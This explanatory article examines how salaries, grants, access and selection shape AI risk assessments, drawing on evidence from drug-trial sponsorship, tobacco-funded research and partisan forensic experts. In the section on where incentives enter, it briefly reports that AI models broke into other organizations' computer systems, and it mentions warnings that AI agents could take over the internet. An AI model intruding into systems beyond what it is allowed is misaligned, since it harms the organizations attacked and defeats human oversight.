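# How institutional and funding incentives shape AI risk assessments

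## What does it mean for incentives to shape a risk assessment?

An AI risk assessment is a judgment about what harm an AI system, or AI as a whole, could do and how likely that harm is. Companies that build AI assess their own products, and charities, academics, investors, campaign groups and governments make assessments too. Most of the people who make them have an income, a career or friendships that their conclusions could affect.

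In September 2026, each side of the public argument about AI attributed the other's position to money. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI should be developed more slowly than it could be; ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports both statements. Critics pointed to both companies' upcoming stock market listings and their wish to set the terms of their own oversight, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, then traced much of the attack on the warnings to accounts with ties to the AI industry,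 its political groups and the White House. Even if all these ties and listings are real, they do not establish how dangerous AI is.

### Five terms

A *conflict of interest* is a situation in which someone's income, career or loyalty could sway a judgment that others trust them to make impartially, whether or not it does. For example, a researcher has one if she owns shares in a small biotechnology company and runs the trial that will decide what they are worth. This distinction between possible and actual influence comes from medicine, where the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* treats a conflict as a fact about someone's situation, not a judgment of their character. A background review for the World Health Organization, *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, instead defines a conflict as a situation in which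 a secondary interest, such as income, actually influences the judgment. Under that definition, reporting a conflict would also mean alleging bias, so the National Academies' definition is more useful here.

The *funding effect*, or sponsorship bias, is the tendency of sponsored research to reach results or conclusions that suit its sponsor. Krimsky's *Combating the Funding Effect in Science* (2010) cites a study of nicotine research, which found that scientists who acknowledged tobacco money typically reported that nicotine or smoking improved mental performance, while those who acknowledged none were more evenly split. The effect is a correlation, and Krimsky's *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012) notes that people often attribute it to bias, sometimes without saying so, but it can have other causes.

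One way incentives shape a risk assessment is through a *selection effect*, in which groups come to differ because funders and employers choose people who already agree with them, without anyone changing their mind. For instance, a foundation that worries about AI may give its grants to researchers who were already worried. Employees also sort themselves. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". His departure left the company's employees very slightly less worried about AI on average.

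*Motivated reasoning* means weighing evidence, often unknowingly, to reach a conclusion one wants. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, gives the example of people who want to believe that they will do well academically and so recall more of their past successes than their failures. She also found that people have to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that when they can't, they often accept the unwelcome answer. Motivated reasoning should therefore have the most influence where the evidence is thin or ambiguous, as much of the evidence about future AI is.

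*Capture* is the steering of a regulator, evaluator or research field toward the interests of the industry it oversees or studies. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a Wall Street Journal columnist accused the American agency for offshore drilling of acting as a rubber stamp for BP. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote that charge as one of many made with little proof. Their own strict definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* reproduces, requires that regulation be directed away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly" and that the industry have brought this about on purpose.

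### Who assesses AI risk, and who pays them

The National Academies list professional advancement, recognition, and favors to friends, family, students and colleagues as incentives alongside financial gain. They explain that conflict-of-interest policies focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, without assuming that it corrupts more. Even small gifts can influence a decision, and the recipient may not notice. In AI, the incentives would include salary, equity (shares in one's employer), research grants, access to unreleased models, status among colleagues, and friendship, since many people who disagree about AI risk have worked together.

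Access can be an incentive, even though it looks little like a bribe. The economist Luigi Zingales observes in *Preventing Economists' Capture* that private data give academics a large advantage in a competitive job market, and that economists need a reputation for treating their sources nicely to get such data. An AI researcher who needs a lab's cooperation to study its newest model is in much the same position.

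To judge how severe a conflict of interest is, the National Academies suggest asking how valuable the secondary interest is, how long and close the relationship has been, and how much discretion the person has. They also suggest asking how much harm a biased judgment could do and whether anyone independent reviews it. By these criteria, a lab employee who has most of her savings in company shares and decides alone which safety tests count has a more severe conflict than a professor who once took a speaking fee from the same company.

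The table sets out five groups. It describes directions in which money could push, and makes no claim that anyone has given way.

| Who assesses | Who pays | What could push the assessment down | What could push it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs, which build the most capable models | Investors and customers | A finding of danger can delay a launch or invite restrictions | Talk of danger can advertise a powerful product or bring rules that smaller rivals cannot meet |
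| Safety organizations, whose work rests on the view that advanced AI may cause severe harm | Foundations and other donors | Staff may want a lab's cooperation, or a job there later | Donors give because they are worried |
| Skeptics, who hold that severe AI risk is overstated | For some, AI companies and their investors; for others, nobody with a stake | Regulation and delay cost the industry money | Very little, except where a critic's own work concerns present-day harms |
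| Academics | Universities, public funders, foundations and sometimes labs | Lab grants, data and job offers | Grants and attention for research on danger |
| Governments | Taxpayers | AI investment brings growth, and officials may hope for industry jobs | Agencies gain budgets and powers, and fear blame for a disaster they missed |

Most of the incentives in the table could push a risk assessment in either direction. This is clearest for the labs. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within two weeks in June 2026, both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public. Investors might want to hear that the product is immensely powerful, but presumably not that a regulator may have to stop it.

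Governments also have a stake in technology firms' success. According to ABC News, President Trump has made deals with technology firms that tie the American economy more closely to their success. His administration also runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates some of the same firms' models.

Skeptics with industry funding come closest to having a one-way incentive. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, called the worries "made up". He has no obvious commercial reason to say the opposite. But skeptics are a mixed group. Johnston also found that some people with no known industry ties posted heavily, and that a few skeptics on the political left dismiss the fears as industry hype.

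Nobody can work out the net push from a row, because the sizes of the pushes are unknown and they may act on different people in one organization. For example, a lab's sales staff and its safety researchers have the same employer but may have quite different reasons to be pleased by a bad test result.

### Where an incentive can enter

Anyone who assesses risk, from a lab writing a risk report (its published account of its models' dangers and its safeguards) to a columnist making a guess, has to decide which hazards to consider, what counts as evidence about them, how probable they are, and what to conclude. Incentives can influence each of these decisions.

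Choosing which hazards to assess is the first step and the hardest to check, because an assessment can be accurate throughout and still omit important hazards. Food Politics' *Industry-funded research #4* reports that in sponsored nutrition studies, the funder's influence usually shows in how researchers frame the question or interpret the results, not in how they conduct the study. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint about AI, telling the Associated Press that renewed talk of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival, pushes aside harms that already exist, such as the use of AI in weapons. If she is right, a lab could mislead the public about risk without understating any hazard it discusses.

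Producing evidence involves many small decisions. The person who runs a drug trial decides who may enter, what outcome to measure and whether to blame a patient's illness on the drug, and the National Academies point out that many of these choices stay hidden. Similarly, someone assessing an AI model has to decide whether to attribute an incident to the model or to the test. After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems, some observers replied that people had switched off some of the guardrails, ABC7 Los Angeles reports.

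*Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes work by the psychologist Scott Plous on reactions to a nuclear breakdown that stopped short of catastrophe. Opponents of the technology felt less safe afterward, while supporters felt safer, presumably because the safeguards had held. In another study that MacCoun reviews, students who tested positive for a fictitious dangerous enzyme were more than twice as likely to retest themselves as students who tested negative. A lab that reruns only its alarming results would be doing the same thing, and so would a campaigner who rechecks only the reassuring ones.

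The third part is a probability, even if the assessor only writes "unlikely". The standard rule for updating on evidence is

P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D)

where H is the hypothesis that the hazard is real, D is the data, and P(H) is the prior, the probability that the assessor gave the hazard beforehand. Suppose that a test result is five times as likely if a model is dangerous as if it is safe. Someone who started at 1 percent should now be at about 5 percent, and someone who started at 20 percent should be at about 56 percent. Both have handled the evidence correctly. MacCoun calls the prior "an open door to personal bias", and an incentive could work on it for years, through the company a person keeps and the things they read, without leaving a mark on any particular report.

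Then there is the verdict. Deciding that a model is too dangerous to release requires a threshold, and decision theory supplies a simple one, which MacCoun gives in slightly different notation:

t = F / (F + M)

An assessor should declare danger when its probability exceeds t = F/(F + M), where F is how bad the assessor thinks a false alarm would be and M is how bad a missed hazard would be. If the two errors seem equally bad, t is 50 percent. If a missed hazard seems 99 times worse, t is 1 percent. Two assessors with these thresholds will give opposite verdicts even if they agree that the probability is 10 percent. Financial interests can influence which threshold an assessor uses. A lab bears most of the loss from holding back a safe model, but everyone shares the harm from a catastrophe, so the lab's commercial interest favors a high t. A campaign group loses little if it delays someone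 else's product, so its interest favors a low t.

### Motive, bias and error

People in disputes like the one of September 2026 tend to treat three questions as one: whether there is an incentive, whether it changed the judgment, and whether the judgment is wrong. Employment contracts, share registers and grant records can settle the first. The second requires some way of knowing what the same person would have concluded without the money. Only evidence about AI can settle the third.

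Most accusations fail at the step from the first to the second. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the new federal railroad commission alone, because as it aged it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one observer with a stake in the outcome expected this.

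MacCoun admits that he shared the common assumption that tobacco companies' scientists had sold their objectivity, and that he was surprised by surveys in which a majority of them accepted that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. This is compatible with the pattern in the nicotine studies, because a scientist can accept that cigarettes kill and still spend a career on the sponsor's questions about concentration.

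A judgment that looks slanted may have an innocent cause. People usually already believe what they want to be true, so a preference and a prior belief predict the same behavior. An investor who dismisses a worrying test result may be protecting his investment, or he may have invested because he already thought AI was harmless. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats this difficulty as one of the central unsolved problems in research on motivated reasoning. It describes one attempt to separate the two, in which participants stated whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then rated the methods of a fictitious study, some without seeing its results. Beliefs and wishes each contributed to the bias.

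If lab employees and academics give different probabilities of catastrophe, at least one group is wrong, but the difference alone doesn't show which, and both could be. Psychologists who study perception can compare a judgment with the true value, but nobody knows the true probability of human extinction. People who accuse others of bias may also be biased themselves. MacCoun reviews research in which partisans assume that they see the world objectively and so infer that ideology or personal interest must be driving opponents who disagree. Both sides do this, and both overestimate how far apart their views are.

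The last step, inferring error from bias, fails because people can reason badly and still be right. A lab that looked only for signs of safety may have built a safe model, and a campaigner whose salary depends on alarm may be warning of a real danger. An assessment can also be wrong when its author has no stake in the result.

When readers have only the word of a lab or a campaigner to go on, the assessor's salary is a fair reason to give that word less weight and to ask for the data. It does not weaken an argument that rests on public evidence. Whether funding should count at all was disputed in chemical safety research, where two reviewers, Conrad and Becker, proposed ten criteria for a study's credibility and deliberately left out industry funding, calling its use "unscientific". Sutton, Woodruff and colleagues (2011) objected in *Conrad and Becker’s “10 Criteria” Fall Short of Addressing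 Conflicts of Interest*. Probably the best reason to side with the objectors comes from the National Academies, which point out that most people who depend on an expert judgment cannot check it, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. This applies with some force to frontier labs, because outsiders have no access to much of what a lab knows about its own models.

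## What did drug and tobacco money do to research?

The funding effect is easiest to measure in medicine. Companies and public bodies run thousands of clinical trials with similar designs, and most published reports name the funder, so a researcher can sort trials by sponsor and count how often each group's results favor the product. Sismondo (2021) writes in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* that researchers have published hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s.

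### The Cochrane review

The main summary of these comparisons is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. They searched four databases for papers that quantitatively compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. They added 27 papers to the 48 in an earlier edition, and by Sismondo's count the 75 papers compare more than 8,000 trials.

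Lundh and colleagues express the differences as risk ratios. A risk ratio is the share of one group in which something happens, divided by the share of another group in which it happens. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, give an example small enough to work by hand. They collected reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews that the sweetener industry had sponsored reported favorable results, compared with 1 of the 23 reviews without an industry sponsor:

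(3/4) ÷ (1/23) = 17.25

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The figure of 17.25 is very rough because one group had only four reviews. Its 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from 2.34 to 127.29.

The Cochrane ratios are much smaller, and most of them are much more precise.

| What industry-sponsored studies had more or less often than others | Risk ratio | 95 percent interval | Papers |
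|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment) | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

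If half of the independent studies of a drug favor it, a ratio of 1.27 means about 64 percent of the sponsored ones do. Lundh and colleagues grade the evidence as moderate for results on efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms. They describe the results on harms as similar in sponsored and independent studies, but an interval from 0.64 to 2.93 would also fit a large effect in either direction. This matters when applying the review to AI risk assessments, which are about harm, because the drug evidence is mostly about benefit.

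The reviewers also found no difference between sponsored and other trials in how researchers randomized patients, whether staff could foresee the next patient's treatment, how well researchers followed patients up, or how selectively they reported outcomes. Sponsored trials did better on blinding. Lundh and colleagues concluded that industry funding brings a bias that the standard quality checks don't explain. Lisa Bero, the senior author, called the evidence "definitive", according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017).

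That may be too strong, since a company could pay mainly for trials of products that already look good, which would do well whoever ran the trial. But that can't explain findings that reverse depending on the sponsor. Mandrioli and colleagues cite trials comparing one statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) with another, in which the results favored whichever statin the sponsor made, even though two statins can't each be better than the other. In their own sample, companies that compete with the sweetener industry by selling sugar and water funded four reviews, and all four reached unfavorable conclusions about sweeteners.

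### How a sound trial can favor its sponsor

Reviewers use quality checks to judge whether a trial answered its question fairly, but a trial can pass all of them even if its sponsor chose a question with an answer that would favor the sponsor.

A company that sells a new drug for depression may test whether the drug beats no treatment, which a regulator needs to know, but never test whether it beats exercise or a cheaper pill, which a patient might like to know. Food companies seem to choose research questions in the same way. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a survey of projects they sponsored, of which 40 percent dealt with lack of physical activity and 10 percent with highly processed food.

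The company then picks the comparator, which is what the other patients in the trial receive. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials used a placebo, another drug from the same company, or the same drug at a different dose. A company that does test a rival's drug can make it seem weak by giving too little, or make its side effects look worse by giving too much, even if the randomization and blinding are flawless.

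A company can also enroll patients who are likely to respond, end the trial before slow side effects appear, or measure a surrogate endpoint, such as cholesterol, instead of the heart attacks that patients care about. Sismondo reports that Merck used most of these design choices in one or another of its published trials of the painkiller rofecoxib, which it withdrew in 2004 because of heart risks.

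A journal article can make negative trials look positive through the way it combines and presents their results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) describes two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had judged negative. A single journal article pooled the two trials, used a method other than the primary one to handle patients who had dropped out, and reported a positive result. Turner and colleagues calculated that pooling alone would have left a difference from placebo of 0.10 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The article's abstract left out the separate, negative results, which first appeared on the fifth page of the results section.

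The simplest method is to leave a trial unpublished. Companies that want approval for a drug must give the FDA the results of all their later-stage trials, so its files include trials that never reached a journal. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used those files to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that in Turner's opinion conveyed a positive result, and only 3 were published as negative or questionable. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 94 percent were positive, while the FDA considered 51 percent of all the trials positive. Overall, the published effect of the drugs was 32 percent larger than the effect in the FDA's data.

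Turner's team could not tell whether companies had held papers back or journals had turned them down. The answer affects how much blame the sponsors deserve, but doctors were misled either way. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues later found that 47 percent of the trials of four newer antidepressants that were not positive were reported honestly, up from 11 percent (on slightly revised counts) for the older ones. The rise came after journals and US law began to require companies to register their trials.

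The last step is wording the conclusion. The conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often than those of other studies did (the Cochrane ratio of 0.83). Sismondo reports an extreme case in which documents from a lawsuit against Forest Laboratories showed that its employees had published conclusions about the antidepressant citalopram that the trial data could not support.

Sismondo thinks that talk of "funding" hides much of the drug industry's influence, because it suggests a professor who receives a grant and feels grateful. About 70 to 75 percent of what the industry spends on trials goes to contract research firms that work for the company, and ghostwriters draft many of the articles. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 of the most-cited recent trials. Industry analysts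 worked on the data in 280 of them, but an industry employee was the first author of only 27. Of the 409 trials with any industry money, 89 percent favored the sponsor's product. That figure doesn't by itself show that the money changed the results, because the study had no independent trials of the same products for comparison, and trials that fail probably attract fewer citations.

### Reviews of passive smoking

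Most people who judge AI risk are doing something closer to weighing other people's published data for a review article than to producing new data in a drug trial.

For *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews. They recorded each review's conclusion, the quality of its methods, whether it was peer-reviewed, and whether its authors had ties to the tobacco industry. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had such ties, 29 (94 percent) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13 percent).

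Barnes and Bero report the difference as an odds ratio. Odds are the number of cases in which something happens divided by the number in which it does not, so here they are 29 to 2 for the first group and 10 to 65 for the second:

(29/2) ÷ (10/65) ≈ 94

After adjustment for quality, peer review, topic and year, the odds ratio was 88.4, with an interval from 16.4 to 476.5. Bero, in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, later rounded this to "about 90 times more likely", which is easy to misread because it compares odds, not probabilities. The risk ratio, 94 percent divided by 13 percent, is about 7. That is still very large, and industry affiliation was the only factor examined that predicted the conclusion. Research on e-cigarettes shows a similar gap. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites an analysis of 94 publications in which 95.1 percent of the studies without financial conflicts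 found potential harm, compared with 7.7 percent of those with tobacco funding.

We can also tell which reviews were wrong, because later evidence has supported the conclusion, reached by both the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences in 1986, that secondhand smoke causes disease. Ten reviews without industry ties were still wrong, and two with ties were right.

The count does not show how the gap arose. Tobacco companies may have hired reviewers who already doubted the danger. In at least one case, though, they influenced the text itself. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* (2005) documents how Philip Morris executives got a researcher to soften the conclusion of his industry-funded review.

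### Research on other causes

In 1954 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies and John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that Hill had persuaded them to fund science instead of shunning it. From 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of the funding decisions. Bero reports that the council spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects" between 1972 and 1991, and that law firms paid for other work on genetic factors in lung disease and on how stress and low-protein diets affect health.

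The same thing happened with secondhand smoke. Three tobacco companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988, and 70 percent of its peer-reviewed projects studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Company executives chose a separate set of projects, and almost two-thirds of those dealt with secondhand smoke. Most measured people's exposure to smoke, not its health effects. Bero thinks the peer-reviewed projects were meant to earn credibility and divert attention, while the companies could use the others in hearings and lawsuits.

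Philip Morris also bought a laboratory in Germany. Its scientists published a study that linked lung cancer with green tea, but the company did not publish their evidence that smoke from a cigarette's burning tip is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. The company also drew on studies that linked children's breathing problems to damp homes, infections, heredity and gas cooking, according to *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing*. In China, British American Tobacco promoted a foundation for liver disease, which *“Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda” in China* interprets as an attempt to draw attention away from smoking.

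*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes that a legal settlement dissolved the council and the center in 1998, but this kind of research continued. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* quotes recent tobacco-funded work that attributes smoking to genetics, learned behavior, social factors and nicotine dependence, without mentioning what tobacco companies do.

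Much of this research may have been accurate. Damp homes are bad for children's lungs, and genes do affect lung disease. Checking the quality of each study would not have caught the problem, which was the choice of which studies to fund. Someone who read the whole literature would have found many causes of lung disease, with tobacco as just one of them.

The companies also tried to change what counted as proof. *The Science for Profit Model* describes their campaign for a rule that would reject any evidence of harm with a risk ratio below 2. The rule would have excluded the evidence on secondhand smoke, which has ratios of about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease. Yet a small increase in risk causes many deaths when millions of people are exposed. The rule would also have excluded the Cochrane finding on drug sponsorship.

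Some of the tobacco industry's research was deceptive. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama published an influential Japanese study linking secondhand smoke with lung cancer. Tobacco companies then paid for another Japanese study to support their argument that such research had counted some smokers as nonsmokers. One of their law firms managed it, and an industry consultant published the results under his name alone. E. Yano, a Japanese researcher who had worked on the study, still had the original data. Bero reports that Yano found the consultant had left out data that did not fit, and that the full data changed the conclusion.

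### Where researchers find no funding effect

The effect does not appear everywhere. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* (Mugambi, Musekiwa and colleagues, 2013) examined 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fibers that feed them. It found no significant link between funding and most of the clinical outcomes or the trial authors' overall conclusions, but it did find one for conclusions about weight gain. Only 11 of the trials had a declared sponsor outside industry, and another 16 named no sponsor, so the review could easily have missed a funding effect as small as Cochrane's.

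In surgery, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counts 11 studies of the question, of which five found an effect and six did not. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* (Jørgensen, Maric and colleagues, 2008) looked at 39 meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of several trials. Forty percent of those with industry support recommended the new drug without reservations, compared with 22 percent of those with nonprofit or no support, but the sample was so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. These results suggest that the size of the effect depends on the field, though they don't refute the Cochrane review.

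People without industry money can be biased too. In *White hat bias* (2010), Mark Cope and David Allison used the title phrase to mean the distortion of findings for a cause that seems righteous. They looked at papers that cited either of two trials of programs to cut children's consumption of sugary drinks. In one trial, fewer children became overweight, but their average body mass index did not change significantly. In the other, the program helped only the heaviest teenagers. About 84 percent of the papers that cited the first trial, and two-thirds of those that cited the second, overstated the evidence for the programs. Only four papers understated it.

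Cope and Allison disclosed income from food and beverage companies, so their count is worth checking, which anyone can do by reading the papers. Researchers on the other side have loyalties too. Bero acknowledges grants from the American Cancer Society, and she expects public health groups to communicate risks in a way that emphasizes harm. She is also an author of the Cochrane review, the sweetener study and the passive smoking study, so those three are less independent of one another than they look.

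Sismondo argues from the Cochrane ratios that industry funding must be what biases trials, since there is no reason to think that other funding skews results in a consistent direction. White hat bias weakens this inference, because if independent researchers lean against a product, they cause part of the gap between their results and those of industry-funded studies. This seems more likely for soft drinks, which have few defenders in public health, than for antidepressants. White hat bias cannot explain Turner's result, because he compared journal articles with the regulator's files on the same trials.

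### How far the comparison with AI goes

*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) compares AI companies with tobacco companies, and part of the comparison holds. AI companies do much of the research on AI safety, fund some of the academics who do the rest, and have become less open about their results. A frontier lab chooses which hazards to test for, runs the tests and decides what to release. It is therefore more like the drug companies Sismondo describes, which in effect write their own studies, than like a donor who pays for someone else's research.

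Even a sound drug trial can be designed or reported in ways that favor its sponsor, and these methods carry over fairly directly to AI risk assessments. A lab can test for hazards that its model is unlikely to pose, compare the model with a more dangerous one, shelve a bad result, or describe a worrying one in calm language. Hiscott cites reports that Meta may have gamed a benchmark, a standardized test of AI models, by submitting a specially tuned version instead of the one it released. If so, this resembles a drug company choosing a dose that makes its drug look good.

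Demands for proof are harder to compare between tobacco and AI. Hiscott quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Epidemiologists had already measured the dangers of secondhand smoke when tobacco companies were disputing them. The most severe harms that people fear from AI have not happened, so someone who asks for more evidence of them may be stalling or may be responding to a real lack of evidence.

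Tobacco is an extreme case. The risk ratio is about 7 for reviews of passive smoking and 1.27 for results in drug studies, and in some fields researchers can't detect an effect. The medical evidence doesn't show where AI belongs in that range. We also know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced them to release millions of internal documents. Bero points out that most industries have never had to do this.

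Neither the Cochrane method nor Turner's can settle the matter for AI. The Cochrane method requires many studies of similar design, and AI has few standardized trials. Turner's requires a regulator with a complete file of the tests that companies ran, including those with unfavorable results. AI also has no agreed outcome measure. Antidepressant trials use established scales, but two evaluators who test the same AI model may measure different abilities and disagree about which of them would make it dangerous.

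Some AI developers also warn about their own product, as Hiscott acknowledges. Barnes and Bero could sort each review into "harmful" or "not harmful" and know which conclusion tobacco companies preferred. But if an AI lab's warnings are partly a bid to control its own oversight, as some critics suspect, an alarming risk report could count as a favorable result for that lab. To measure the funding effect in AI, researchers would first have to decide which findings the sponsor prefers, and critics of the labs disagree about that.

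## Does money change judgment, or only who gets heard?

As with the reviews of passive smoking, a gap between the risk estimates of AI researchers with different employers could arise because money changes researchers' minds, because it affects which researchers get heard, or both. A remedy for one of these problems does little to fix the other.

### Five researchers and two funders

Suppose that five equally able researchers have each privately estimated the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Their estimates are 1, 2, 5, 10 and 30 percent, which average 9.6 percent. A foundation that worries about AI hires the two most worried researchers, and an industry group hires the two least worried. The public then hears from two camps, with these averages:

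(10 + 30) / 2 = 20 percent

(1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5 percent

One average is more than 13 times the other, even though nobody has changed their mind or written anything they don't believe. The researcher at 5 percent is in the middle of the field, but the public never hears from her because she has no funder.

Suppose instead that the four hired researchers all started at 5 percent, and that after some years on the payroll two had moved up to 10 and 30 percent and two had moved down to 1 and 2 percent. The published figures would be the same. To tell the two histories apart, we would need to know what the four thought before they were hired, or they would have to be assigned to employers at random.

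If funders only select, each researcher's estimate is as good as it was before she had a funder, and a reader is wrong to discount it because of her salary. However, the number of experts on each side is better evidence about the funders' budgets than about AI. Hearing from the people nobody hired would help, for example by surveying the whole field or drawing names by lot, but changing how funders pay their researchers would not. With these numbers, the four hired researchers average 10.75 percent, close to the average for all five, so two opposed funders with similar budgets may leave the overall average about right and mainly exaggerate the disagreement. If only the industry group had money, the public would hear an estimate of 1.5 percent.

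If funders influence the people they hire, choosing assessors by lot is not enough, because those chosen would move toward the funder's view once they started work. The remedy has to change the conditions of the job, for example by paying assessors from a neutral source or not telling them which side asked for the report.

### Experts in court

American courts have a similar problem. When a state wants to keep a sex offender confined after his sentence ends, each side may hire a psychologist to assess how dangerous he is. Many use the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), on which the evaluator gives the offender up to 40 points for traits such as superficial charm. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) describes a study of 23 Texas trials in which the prosecution's experts gave much higher scores than the defense's,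 with a gap of 1.03 standard deviations.

Lawyers look for experts who will help them, so the gap might have existed before anyone was hired. Murrie and Boccaccini, who worked on this research, write in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (2014) that only a true experiment can show whether lawyers pick sympathetic experts or experts come to favor the side that picks them.

Experts also choose which clients to accept. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists who they would work for in death penalty cases. About 68 percent would work for any of the prosecution, the defense or the court, and 20 percent would work for none of them. Another 9 percent would work for the defense but not the prosecution, and nobody would do the reverse. Average support for the death penalty, on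 a scale from 1 to 9, was 2.04 among those who refused only the prosecution and 3.33 among those who would work for anyone.

This filter is weaker than it looks, because most experts who would work for one side would also work for the other. From Neal's figures, those willing to work for the prosecution averaged 3.33, and those willing to work for the defense averaged 3.18. A lawyer who chooses carefully among the willing experts could produce a much larger difference. Neal also argues that selection and influence can compound, since a lawyer may hire an expert who already leans toward the lawyer's side and then push her further.

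### The same files for two sides

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this question. The researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of free training on two standard instruments, the PCL-R and the Static-99R, if they returned a few weeks later to score offenders' files for a fee. 108 of them came back, and the researchers chose at random which side each would believe they were working for.

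Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes a retired lawyer who met each expert for about 15 minutes, claiming to represent the prosecution to some and the defense to others. He told the first group that the offenders the prosecution brought to trial were especially likely to reoffend, and the second that not every sex offender poses a high risk. He hinted to both groups that there might be more work later. Everyone's files came from the same old cases, and only four experts guessed the truth.

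The experts who thought they worked for the prosecution gave higher scores. Researchers express the size of such a gap as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, d gives the chance that a randomly chosen prosecution expert scores an offender higher than a randomly chosen defense expert does. That chance would be 50 percent if there were no bias.

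| Instrument | Judgment required | Effect size (d) | Chance that the prosecution expert scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCL-R | More: the evaluator infers personality traits | 0.55 to 0.85 | 65 to 73 percent |
| Static-99R | Less: the scoring is more structured | 0.14 to 0.42 | 54 to 62 percent |

The PCL-R figures come from the three cases with a clear effect, where the gap averaged about three points. In 29 percent of all possible pairings of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Pacific Standard quotes Boccaccini as saying ordinary disagreement would produce such a gap less than 3 percent of the time. The evidence for the Static-99R is weaker. RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013), a repost of a forensic psychologist's account of the study, reports a statistically significant gap in one of four cases,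 while Short reports none.

Random assignment rules out selection, so this is evidence of influence. It isn't clear how much of that influence came from money. Both groups earned the same fee, but each expert had heard a partisan talk from one side and had some reason to hope for more work from that side.

Experts on the same side also disagreed widely. In one case, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores from about 12 to 35, and the defense's from about 17 to 34. Even where d was 0.85, the side an expert worked for accounted for only about 15 percent of the variation in scores. A lawyer who knew which experts tended to score high could gain far more than three points by choosing among them. The experiment therefore shows that working for one side influences an expert's scores, but the spread among experts also leaves a lot of room for selection.

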